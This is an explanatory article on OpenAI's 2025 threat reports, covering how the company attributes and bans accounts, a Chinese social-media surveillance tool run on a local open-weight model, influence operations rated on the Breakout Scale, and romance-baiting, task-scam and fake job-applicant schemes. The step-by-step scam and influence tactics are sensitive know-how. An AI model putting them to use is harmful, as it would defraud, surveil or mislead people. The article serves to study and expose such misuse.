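# OpenAI's February and October 2025 reports on surveillance, influence and scam operations

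## What the two reports are and how OpenAI builds a case

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, publishes threat reports on misuse that it has found on its own service and acted against. The reports of February and October 2025 describe users whom the company banned for, among other things, drafting plans for surveillance tools that they said would serve Chinese authorities, running influence operations (attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them) and defrauding people online. OpenAI publishes very little of the conversations behind these cases, so how far a reader can trust the reports depends on how the company builds a case and what it admits it could not see.

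### Publication history

OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) on 21 February 2025. Its 35 pages contain eight case studies: one on surveillance, three on influence operations, two on scams, one on fraudulent job applicants and one on hackers. On the page announcing the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described OpenAI as the first AI lab to publish reports on such disruptions. The October report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), followed on 7 October. Its 37 pages contain seven chapters: three on hacking, two on influence operations, one on scams and one on China. Some chapters cover more than one case. The scam chapter describes networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and the China chapter describes several separate users.

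Both reports belong to a series that OpenAI began in February 2024. An early one, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, appeared in May 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published between the two reports on 5 June 2025, described ten cases, four of them with a likely Chinese origin. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2026, then moved to narrower reports on one or two cases each. The most recent is *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. By then the company had exposed 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

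On the page announcing the October 2025 report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks. That total covers the whole series of reports since February 2024, not just the October one. It can't be converted into a number of accounts, because OpenAI seldom gives one. OpenAI counted five accounts in an Iranian case and "dozens" in the job-applicant case, but elsewhere in the two reports it usually writes of "a cluster" or "a set".

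### From a lead to a ban

Some of OpenAI's cases start with a tip from another company. Meta, for example, alerted OpenAI to the accounts behind the task scam in the February report. A task scam offers easy paid online work, then demands fees before the victim can withdraw the "earnings". Other cases start with OpenAI's own detection, which the company describes only in general terms, as traditional investigative techniques combined with its own AI tools. For most of the February cases, OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention to the accounts.

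Investigators then look for other accounts related to the first. They can group accounts by shared subject matter. In the February surveillance case, which OpenAI named "Peer Review", one user wrote sales pitches for a monitoring tool while another account debugged code for it. A single account can also connect operations that looked unrelated. One of the five Iranian accounts had produced articles for two websites that analysts had assigned to separate campaigns, and OpenAI treated this only as a sign of a possible link between the operators. The company also refers to technical indicators and "other findings" that it does not publish, so outsiders cannot reproduce the grouping.

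Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an account or campaign, with a stated degree of confidence. OpenAI reaches it by combining several kinds of evidence. The "Peer Review" operators prompted in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese business hours, and the volume and variety of their activity suggested people typing rather than a script. The choice of Chinese characters can narrow the attribution further. In a February 2026 case, OpenAI noticed that people posing as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy prompted in the simplified characters typical of the mainland rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. Many operators also use a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that Russian users need one because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Investigators also compare the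 activity with campaigns that other researchers have exposed, looking for the same websites, accounts, themes or habits.

Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own. A VPN mostly hides a user's location, and mainland China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines. Language can also mislead. The February report describes a romance-baiting scam, in which scammers build a false relationship with a victim and then steer them into a fake investment. The people behind it seem to have worked mainly in Chinese, but from Cambodia. The signs are stronger evidence when combined, but even then OpenAI sometimes declines to say where an operation comes from. The fraudulent job applicants behaved much like a scheme that Microsoft and Google had connected to North Korea, but OpenAI wrote that it could not determine their location or nationality.

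OpenAI indicates how confident it is in each attribution through its wording. It describes a network as "potentially affiliated" with an operation from China, says an account "likely" originated there, and considers a scam center "highly likely" to be in Myanmar. Neither report defines these terms, so it is hard to know whether "very likely" and "highly likely" mean different things. The statement that accounts likely originated in China also covers only where the operators were and leaves open who employed them.

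Investigators next search social networks and websites for the text that the model generated, which is often how they find out what a batch of comments was for. Sometimes the match is inexact. One Iranian operator seems to have had the generated articles rephrased before publication. OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions, and the comparison indicated that the published text was very probably a rewrite. Sometimes investigators find no match, as with the short political comments in "Peer Review". This step gives outsiders the most evidence to check. Anyone can confirm that a post or an article exists, who published it and how many people reacted, but they have to take OpenAI's word that ChatGPT wrote it.

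OpenAI bans users for breaking its usage policies, so it doesn't need to establish that they committed a crime. A ban removes them from ChatGPT, though some operators try to come back. It doesn't affect their accounts elsewhere. In one influence case from October, OpenAI acknowledged that part of the network on X had continued after the ban, and that the Philippine news site Philstar had found it independently.

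OpenAI shares findings with social media companies, hosting providers, researchers and in some cases the authorities. Recipients may report back what they learn, which can help identify who is behind an operation. After OpenAI shared its information on the romance-baiting scam, Meta investigated and reported that the activity appeared to come from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia.

### The template of a case study

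A standard case study has four headings. Under "actor," OpenAI states whom it banned and where it thinks they were. "Behavior" covers their language, working hours and tools, and how they divided up tasks. Under "completions," the technical term for a model's output, OpenAI describes the text, code or images the model produced in answer to their prompts. "Impact" covers what OpenAI could establish about the operation's effect.

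Looking beyond content is useful because the text of a post may not explain how many people saw it. In February 2026 OpenAI observed that some posts from one batch of AI-generated text had drawn tens of thousands of views while others had drawn almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

The October chapters on scams and on China are organized by theme instead of by this template. They have no heading for impact, so readers have to find the statements about effect in the text. By August 2026, OpenAI had replaced the two middle headings with "AI activity" and "non-AI activity". These better suited an operation centered on a website full of copied academic articles that ChatGPT had not written.

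### What OpenAI can and cannot see

OpenAI can see what users type, paste and upload, and what its models return. Users in these cases submitted screenshots for translation, drafts of sales pitches, faulty code, messages from the people they were trying to defraud, and reviews of their own job performance. A chatbot company may therefore see an operation's plans, drafts and reports to bosses, whereas a social network usually sees the finished posts. In June 2025 OpenAI said that fraudulent job applicants had become more efficient but also more exposed by building AI into every step of their process.

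OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. It can watch someone debug a program without learning whether anyone ever ran it, or read a proposal addressed to a government client without learning whether the client exists. In scam cases, it may see a victim's messages because the scammer pasted them in for translation, but it still can't tell whether money moved. It also can't see what users do with other companies' models. Several of the banned users worked with more than one model, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer seeing how they are used. The February report's surveillance tool appeared to run on such a model, and OpenAI wrote that assessing the tool's impact would need information from others.

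Much of the most striking material is what users claimed. When a user writes that a tool serves the security services, OpenAI has seen only the claim. In June 2025 one user stated in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI had no independent evidence for it. Users have motives to exaggerate, especially in pitches to clients and reports to superiors. OpenAI can occasionally corroborate what users write. In the same June case, people using the accounts had drafted a review of how staff ran the operation, and the behavior investigators then saw on social media closely matched it. Claims about scams are harder to corroborate, and OpenAI conceded in 2026 that its main evidence for the scale of one romance scam was the scammers' own input.

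The sample also includes only people who chose an American chatbot and whom OpenAI caught, so it can't be used to estimate how common these uses of AI are, in China or anywhere else. OpenAI called its October findings on China "a limited snapshot" because the activity seemed to come from individuals rather than institutions adopting its models.

### The gray zone

Most of the banned users' requests would have been unremarkable from anyone else. In October 2025 OpenAI used the term "gray zone" for requests that are harmless or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. Translating a chatty comment about golf is an ordinary request, but it looks like part of a scam when the same account has also supplied a biography for a fictitious young woman who dabbles in online investment, and goes on to translate messages urging a man to move money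 into a trading app. The Myanmar scam center used ChatGPT to organize schedules and allocate dormitory places. Some of the Iranian accounts spent more time on materials for teaching English and Spanish than on propaganda.

A filter that judges each prompt by itself will let nearly all of this through, and a stricter one would obstruct many translators, programmers and language teachers. OpenAI therefore judges "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Its models can still refuse openly malicious requests. OpenAI reported such refusals in the hacking cases, one in February and three in October, and found no sign that its models had given the hackers new offensive capabilities. Investigators handle less obvious misuse by looking at an account, or a group of accounts, over time.

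Judging accounts by patterns of requests seems the right approach, but it makes OpenAI's decisions harder for outsiders to check. A third party could inspect a single forbidden request and agree about it, whereas only OpenAI can see the whole history needed to identify a pattern. OpenAI gives no figure in either report for accounts it banned by mistake.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI grades the impact of influence operations, but not of scams or surveillance. It uses the scale from *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper by Ben Nimmo, who later became an author of both 2025 reports. The paper sets out six categories, based on whether an operation stays on one platform and in one community or spreads beyond them.

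| Category | What puts an operation there |
|---|---|
| 1 | It spreads within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities |
| 4 | It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | High-profile individuals, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
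| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The number of posts does not determine an operation's category. An operation can publish thousands of comments on four platforms and remain in Category 2 if only its own accounts reply. In the two 2025 reports, the ratings of new activity range from the low end of Category 2 to a single Category 4. The first Category 5 in the series came in October 2026, as Bot Mutiny reported.

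Because the criteria are observable, outsiders can correct a rating, as they did for a Russian operation that OpenAI had placed in Category 3 in 2024. OpenAI chose that category partly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in October 2025.

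The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind or behavior. Brookings, the think tank that published it, presents this as an advantage because changes in behavior are very hard to observe from outside. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a more serious objection, which is that the scale suits operations that seek virality but works less well for those that don't need a wide audience, such as those that build relationships inside a small community. A campaign to intimidate one exiled critic might succeed completely and still rank lowest on the scale.

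## Accounts linked to Chinese surveillance

OpenAI described one surveillance case, "Peer Review", in February 2025 and several more in October. The Breakout Scale can't be used to measure these cases because their end product is a report for an official rather than a public post.

### The four workstreams of "Peer Review"

The "Peer Review" operators also did ordinary research on American think tanks and on politicians and officials in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. OpenAI compared this to how people used search engines before chatbots. The information was public, and students and journalists make similar requests every day.

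The operators also uploaded screenshots of English-language documents for ChatGPT to translate and analyze. Some were announcements, possibly copied from social media, of protests in Western cities for the rights of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose homeland, Xinjiang, the Chinese government keeps under especially heavy surveillance. Others seemed to concern diplomacy and government business in the Indo-Pacific. OpenAI could not tell whether the documents were authentic or how the operators had obtained them.

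In a third workstream, the operators used ChatGPT to write short and medium-length comments about US politics and Chinese dissident organizations, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. For some comments, they asked it to write as an English speaker called "Thompson". The comments look like material for an influence operation, but OpenAI did not find them online. They may have been drafts or tests, or the platforms may have removed them before OpenAI looked.

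The rest of the work concerned a social media listening tool, software that collects and analyzes posts from many platforms. Companies use such tools to learn what customers think of their products, and police forces use them too. The operators called theirs the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" and had ChatGPT write sales text for it and debug its code. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*, Nimmo said OpenAI had not uncovered an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before.

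### From a post to an embassy

The operators said Qianyue collected posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. They said it looked for conversations about Chinese politics and society, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and sent the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had already been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in countries including Germany, Britain and the United States.

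They also claimed that the reports were in real time. If so, an embassy official might have read a Berlin resident's post about the time and place of a rally before the rally began. Such a tool would be useful for transnational repression, a government's effort to monitor, threaten or silence critics living abroad. Many Chinese critics abroad have relatives in China whom the police can visit.

The evidence gets weaker at each step of this chain. OpenAI saw the sales text and code that appeared designed to run the tool. The code makes it more likely that somebody was building something, since people seldom debug a program that exists only in sales material. But OpenAI did not see the tool collect any posts, and it could not verify that any embassy or agent received a report. That claim would help sell the tool whether or not it was true. OpenAI could ban the accounts without settling the point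 because its policies prohibit communications surveillance and the unauthorized monitoring of individuals, whoever the customer is.

The account that debugged the code also debugged a program apparently meant for analyzing malware, and used ChatGPT to write what looked like an end-of-year performance review. In the review, the user claimed to have produced phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, for unspecified clients in China. OpenAI found no sign that AI had written those emails. The sales pitches and the mention of clients suggest a contractor more than a government office.

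Chinese companies do offer this kind of product to the state. The best-documented example is GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The New York Times* reported on its internal documents in August 2025, and Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, treated them as an unusually detailed view into such a business. In a presentation addressed to officials, GoLaxy claimed to monitor 9.66 million Twitter users. It also claimed to have identified more than 3,000 main participants in two political controversies from among those users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong. It listed China's Ministry of State Security among the bodies that had deployed parts of its system. The presentation refers to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent, so it probably predates ChatGPT. GoLaxy's presentation is a sales pitch too. It makes a product like Qianyue more plausible,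 but it isn't evidence that Qianyue had customers.

### Why a ban does not stop the tool

The model that appeared most often in the Qianyue code was "llama3.1:8b", run through Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on a user's own machine. Meta released the Llama 3.1 family of open-weight models in July 2024. The "8b" version is the smallest, with about eight billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and can run on a desktop computer with a good graphics card.

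With this arrangement, the collecting software sends each post to a model on the same machine, which returns a translation, a label or a summary. No request has to go to OpenAI or Meta, so neither company can cut off the operators' access. Meta can't recall the model files once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. A small model writes worse than the large commercial ones, but deciding whether a post advertises a protest is fairly easy.

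The operators used ChatGPT for debugging and sales text. A ban removes that help and may slow the operators down, but it would not stop the tool from running if it already works. Other models can also debug code, and the same account had already referred to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and to a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The ban also prevents OpenAI from seeing what these users do next.

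None of this establishes that Llama was ever used to monitor anyone, since OpenAI did not see the code in use. A programmer can also swap one model for another by changing a line or two. Meta did not confirm that the operators had used Llama. It said that, if they had, Llama would have been just one of many available models, including Chinese ones (eWeek, citing Bloomberg). Meta has an interest in saying so, but the operators did have alternatives. Qianyue's reliance on a foreign model would not be unusual. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it very likely that China's military and defense industry had used generative models, some of them from foreign companies, to develop intelligence tools.

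### The October cases

The October report covers more cases than the February one but says much less about each, usually a paragraph. The users typically wanted help designing or promoting monitoring tools, and did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Others wanted information about particular people or events.

| Case | What the user asked for | What ChatGPT supplied | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
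| Social media "probe" | Promotional materials and project plans for a tool to scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content | OpenAI does not describe the output; ChatGPT did none of the scanning | Whether the government client existed and whether any government body used the tool |
| "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" | Help with a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records | OpenAI does not describe the output; the user did not ask for help building the system | What technology the user had in mind and whether any government body used such a system |
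| Critic's account on X | The sources of the account's funding | Public information, without the funding sources | Why the user wanted to know and what they did next |
| Petition in Mongolia | The identities of the organizers | Public information, without the organizers' identities | Why the user wanted to know and what they did next |
| Daily news | Summaries of breaking news relevant to China, including on the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday | OpenAI does not describe the output | Who read the summaries |

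The "probe" closely resembles Qianyue. Both cover five of the same platforms, and in both cases the users claimed to be working for the Chinese state. But OpenAI does not connect the two, and almost any listening tool would cover those five platforms.

The Uyghur proposal is more alarming because it concerns where people physically go. The system would check ticket bookings against police records and give early warning of a journey if the passenger belonged to the category "Uyghur-related and high-risk". The word "inflow" suggests that the warning was for the authorities at the destination. Most of this is matching two databases, which does not require a language model. Getting the data is harder, and a private user could hardly obtain police records without official help. That fits OpenAI's judgment that the user was likely connected to a government entity. The category was also left undefined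 in the proposal, so it is impossible to tell whether a traveler would need a criminal record, a relative under suspicion, or only a Uyghur name to fall into it.

OpenAI mentions no refusal in either of these cases, so ChatGPT probably wrote at least part of what the users wanted. It is unclear whether the model withheld any information in the cases of the X account and the petition. ChatGPT has no access to bank records or account holders' private data, so it may have had no more information to provide. Collecting scattered public information in one place can still help someone identify an anonymous critic.

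OpenAI gave more detail about ChatGPT's output in a later case. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), published in June, describes users who wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked for a concept for an AI system to monitor online opinion. They wanted it to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" automatically, download videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. By contrast, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a Simon Fraser University study, tested ChatGPT's public website in May 2026 and obtained substantive surveillance guidance for 33 of 55 plain-language requests. The requests were designed to show the range of possible answers, not to estimate a general rate.

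### Individual users and institutional work

OpenAI cautioned that the uses in its October report appeared "individual rather than institutional", but it could see only how its own models were used. A police department could use AI throughout its work without appearing in OpenAI's data, and it would have good reason to choose another supplier because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a user who seems to have worked in such a department. It had banned a single account linked to this user, who was associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. CNN compared the account to a journal in which the operative kept track of the network.

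The work described in these reports was on a much larger scale than the use of ChatGPT. According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of fake accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams supposedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models on their own machines. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that there was evidence of only one ChatGPT account behind all of it.

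OpenAI could check some of the user's other claims and found good support for several. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month and had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help in planning. Investigators found that a hashtag from the report had begun to appear in late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that OpenAI's models did not seem to have made.

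Other matches concerned Chinese dissidents. The user described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 of them. The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation known for using many accounts that attract little engagement. The user also described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, an activist who was still alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a hoax in 2023.

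Some of the most serious claims remain unconfirmed. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident living in America, and forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media account removed. OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove everything the user wrote, partly because much of it happened offline or left traces that only the platforms could see.

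The staffing figures come from a user who was reporting on their own side's work and had a reason to make it look large. But the user also recorded that fewer than 150 (0.3%) of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms drew more than 300 shares or comments, and that the platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. People who invent successes for their superiors usually leave out such failures, so these admissions make the user's other claims somewhat more credible.

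This case is consistent with OpenAI's October caveat but makes it much less reassuring. One person used ChatGPT as an editor, while the organization they described had its own staff and probably its own models, so banning the account deprived it of very little. The small number of ChatGPT accounts in the October cases is therefore no guide to the size of the projects behind them. The user who drafted the Uyghur proposal could have been a junior official with an idea or a member of a large team, and their use of ChatGPT would have looked the same.

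By June 2026 OpenAI had also found a case that does not fit well into its distinction between individual and institutional use. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that a cluster of accounts likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. The team used ChatGPT throughout its routine work to generate comments and images, write code to automate logins, and produce reports on how to keep fake Facebook accounts from being detected. This was more organized than a few officials trying out a chatbot, but the user was a contractor, not the government itself.

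## Influence campaigns and online scams

Outsiders can look up a newspaper article planted by an influence operation or count the replies to its posts, but they can't find out whether an embassy ever read a report from Qianyue. In the two reports, OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to rate five operations by how far their content spread beyond their own accounts.

| Operation | Report | Likely origin | What it published | Category |
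|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored Discontent" | February | China | Comments against a dissident; Spanish-language articles critical of the US | 4 |
| "Empowering Ghana" | February | A company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana | Posts and articles supporting a presidential candidate | 2 |
| Iranian accounts | February | Iran | Tweets and articles against Israel and the US | Low end of 2 |
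| "Stop News" | October | Russia | Articles and videos praising Russia's role in Africa or criticizing Ukraine | 2 |
| "Nine—emdash Line" | October | China | Posts about the South China Sea, Philippine politics and Hong Kong activists | 2 |

### Articles in Latin American newspapers

The operators of "Sponsored Discontent" used ChatGPT for two kinds of writing. One was short comments, many in English, attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who used to teach at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. Operators typically asked ChatGPT to respond to one of her tweets or videos. Some comments questioned her knowledge of Taiwan or Chinese history, and others accused her of visa irregularities. Accounts posing as Americans and Indians posted the English comments on X, where hardly anyone reacted. OpenAI wrote that it might have attributed the activity to Spamouflage if it had seen only these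 comments.

The same operators produced long Spanish articles that blamed both main parties for homelessness, fentanyl, political violence and other American problems. They asked ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese-language articles that were already public. News sites often published the results the same day, especially in the weeks before the 2024 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Peru. Almost all the sites credited the same person, whom some identified as the legal representative of Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes to be a Chinese company.

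OpenAI matched 19 published headlines to text from its models. Fourteen appeared in Peru (on La República, El Popular, Líbero and Wapa), two in Mexico, two in Ecuador and one in Spain. All four Peruvian sites belong to the publisher Grupo La República, so a single business arrangement could account for most of the list. Wapa marked one article as "patrocinado", or sponsored, and the operators used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization. Both details suggest paid placement but don't establish that anyone paid for the other articles.

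OpenAI chose Category 4 "because of the wide readership" of the news sites, but acknowledged that it could not determine engagement with the articles. The rating therefore reflects how many people visit the sites, and nobody outside the newspapers knows how many opened the articles. Readers of Líbero, a sports daily, may have had little interest in an essay on the absurdity of masculinity. It is also debatable whether a paid article counts as a breakout at all. Category 4 is for content that mainstream media amplify, which normally means that a newsroom came across the material and chose to repeat it, not that a newspaper sold space for it. An article in a national newspaper does look more credible than a tweet, but this operation may have reached Category 4 simply by paying for publication.

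Leaked Russian documents give some idea of what such placements might cost. *Ghost Journalists, Cash and Kremlin Scripts* (Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes the records of "The Company", an influence network under Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Its staff recorded spending about $280,000 to place roughly 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets between June and October 2024, or about $1,100 per article. The average was $530 at the site Realpolitik and $2,500 at the newspaper Ámbito. At the overall average, the 19 articles in OpenAI's list would have cost about $21,000.

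The real prices may have been lower than those listed. All 15 outlets the journalists interviewed denied taking Russian money. Two people acknowledged that outside parties had paid for articles, but said they had received far less than the documents listed. They attributed the articles to businesspeople unhappy with Argentina's economy or its president, Javier Milei. The spreadsheets also list some articles twice, and Maxime Audinet, a specialist in Russian politics, warned against taking all the figures at face value because corruption is endemic in the Russian propaganda system. The leak is still useful for judging a Category 4 rating. The Company wanted to damage Milei and end Argentine support for Ukraine, but Milei's party did well in the 2025 legislative elections, and his government kept backing Ukraine long after the articles appeared.

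OpenAI later became more cautious about planted articles. In February 2026 it placed two operations "towards the low end" of Category 4, one for articles on regional Argentine news sites and the other for articles on African ones. Many of the African articles were credited to Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained political scientist. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he existed. Godsin's name also appears in The Company's records for Realpolitik, which strengthens OpenAI's judgment that the user behind the African articles was likely in Russia.

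### How "Empowering Ghana" inflated its audience

"Empowering Ghana" presented itself as a youth initiative in the months before Ghana's December 2024 presidential election. It supported the vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, against the former president, John Mahama. Its website gave a street address in Australia. OpenAI linked the operation to a company called DigitSol but did not name a client. The operators used ChatGPT to write website articles, social media posts, and replies to those posts.

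The campaign looked popular on Instagram, where many of its posts had 30 to 32 comments, all favorable to Bawumia. OpenAI's investigators had seen the operators ask ChatGPT for comments in sets of 30, which a single account would then post. In some cases the investigators found all 30 under one post. That leaves zero to two comments per post that might have come from real people. OpenAI applied this estimate to most of the posts without matching every set, which seems reasonable given how regular the totals were.

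The Instagram account also had about 900,000 followers. ChatGPT can't create followers, so OpenAI couldn't see where they came from and relied on public Instagram data. In that data, 54% of the followers, nearly half a million accounts, also followed an account about Australian legislation. It seems unlikely that so many people interested in Ghanaian politics would share that interest. It is more likely that someone bought fake followers for both accounts from the same supplier, though OpenAI concluded only that the following was probably inflated. The overlap doesn't establish whether the other 46% were real.

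The campaign's other accounts give a better idea of its audience. It had 1,535 followers on X and just over 1,500 subscribers on YouTube, and its tweets typically drew no more than a few dozen reactions. OpenAI found no mainstream coverage of the campaign's content. Anyone could have noticed the odd overlap among the Instagram followers, but the comments would have been hard to explain without seeing the prompts, which the company had.

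### Iran, "Stop News" and "Nine—emdash Line"

The Iranian account that connected two known operations generated English articles for a website of the International Union of Virtual Media, which Reuters exposed in 2018, and French texts for a website in a network Microsoft calls STORM-2035. The Iranian accounts' content attracted little attention. The main X account OpenAI examined had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts.

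The Russian operators of "Stop News" resumed work after OpenAI first banned them in 2024, and moved toward video. They gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a script, and had the model translate it into French. In the most elaborate cases, they divided the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's model. Some of the scripts appeared in clips with an AI-generated newsreader.

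These efforts made little difference on X, where the main account had 172 followers and no post had more than four retweets. Fifty YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, ranging from 126 to 37,000 per video. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them, so the views did not raise the rating. A video can influence people who don't share it, but view counts don't measure how many viewers were real or how long they watched.

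OpenAI moved the "Stop News" operation from Category 3 to Category 2 because its partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. VIGINUM examined the network for a joint report with Britain's Foreign Office and the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), which EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) dates to 12 June 2025. It found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws in the British sites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI had mistaken the operators' own material for outside support, the kind of error it avoided with the comments in Ghana. VIGINUM also found that the network used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it, so exposure seems to have changed the operators' methods without stopping them.

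OpenAI named one operation "Nine—emdash Line" after the boundary that China claims in the South China Sea and the em dashes in its AI-generated posts. The posts accused Vietnam of harming the sea's environment and the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs. Other posts, written in Cantonese, attacked Hong Kong democracy activists such as Jimmy Lai. In one case, the same operator generated criticism of the activists and then a reply defending them, and posted them from different accounts. Often the only replies to a post came from the operation itself.

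The Philippine Star found part of this network without access to ChatGPT records. It used data from the Indian firm Thinkfi to identify 71 automated accounts, according to the Daily Tribune's *Virtual WPS warfare on X* (2025). The accounts published almost 1,000 identical or similar posts against Vietnam between November 2024 and June 2025, often within minutes of each other and with the same unusual use of tabs instead of spaces. This is good independent evidence of coordination, although it can't show who wrote the posts. The repetition is surprising, because the operators could have asked ChatGPT to reword every message.

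### A romance-baiting conversation

OpenAI could often follow a scam more closely than an influence operation because the scammers pasted in both sides of their conversations. It used these conversations to reconstruct how the romance-baiting scam in the February report usually unfolded.

A typical conversation begins under a social media post that may be months or years old. The target is a man over 40, often in a medical profession, who has written about golf. An account with a photograph of a young woman replies with a friendly comment and a question, which encourages him to answer. If he does, the two appear to move to private messages. Within days the "woman" suggests a more secure messaging app, perhaps saying that she distrusts social media or will soon be somewhere without access to it. The scammer mostly works in Chinese and uses ChatGPT to translate the man's Japanese or English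 messages and the replies to them.

The messages become more affectionate, and if the target asks for photographs, he gets excuses. The "woman" then mentions she has made a lot of money from cryptocurrency, foreign exchange or gold by following the advice of a relative in finance. She offers to guide him through an investment. He transfers money into a trading app, and the scammer encourages him to add more by talking up his profits. When he tries to withdraw them, the scammer tells him he has to pay a fee first or gives some other reason why he can't have the money.

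Many conversations ended much earlier, when the target recognized the scam or asked the scammer to leave him alone. Others included references to individual transactions of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI thought suggested that some targets had lost money.

### Task scams and false job applicants

Task scams also end with a blocked withdrawal, but they lure targets with a job offer. The scammers in the February case, likely working from Cambodia, used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day for a few hours. A "mentor" then taught the target to write five-star reviews on websites that imitated luxury brands. The target completed 25 to 35 reviews a day on a training account, where the "earnings" rose quickly.

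To withdraw the money, the target had to pay an "activation fee". The mentor suggested borrowing the fee from friends or family and became aggressive if the target hesitated. Unlike a romance-baiting victim, who has to be persuaded to invest, a task-scam victim believes they have already earned the money and need only pay a fee to receive it. Many targets were still suspicious, and OpenAI judged that the scam probably succeeded only rarely.

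The fraudulent job applicants in the same report used ChatGPT to write résumés for invented people, make up references, and answer interview questions. They also used it to draft posts recruiting real people to host company laptops at home or lend their identities for background checks. Once hired, they used ChatGPT to do the work, including writing code, and to invent excuses for avoiding video calls. An employer might therefore pay for competent work without knowing who was doing it or where.

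### The October scam networks

By October, OpenAI was describing scams as a sequence of "ping, zing, sting". The ping is the first contact, such as a text message or an advertisement. The zing creates excitement or fear, and the sting extracts money or information. The terms apply whether or not scammers use AI, and fit both the romance-baiting scam and the task scam.

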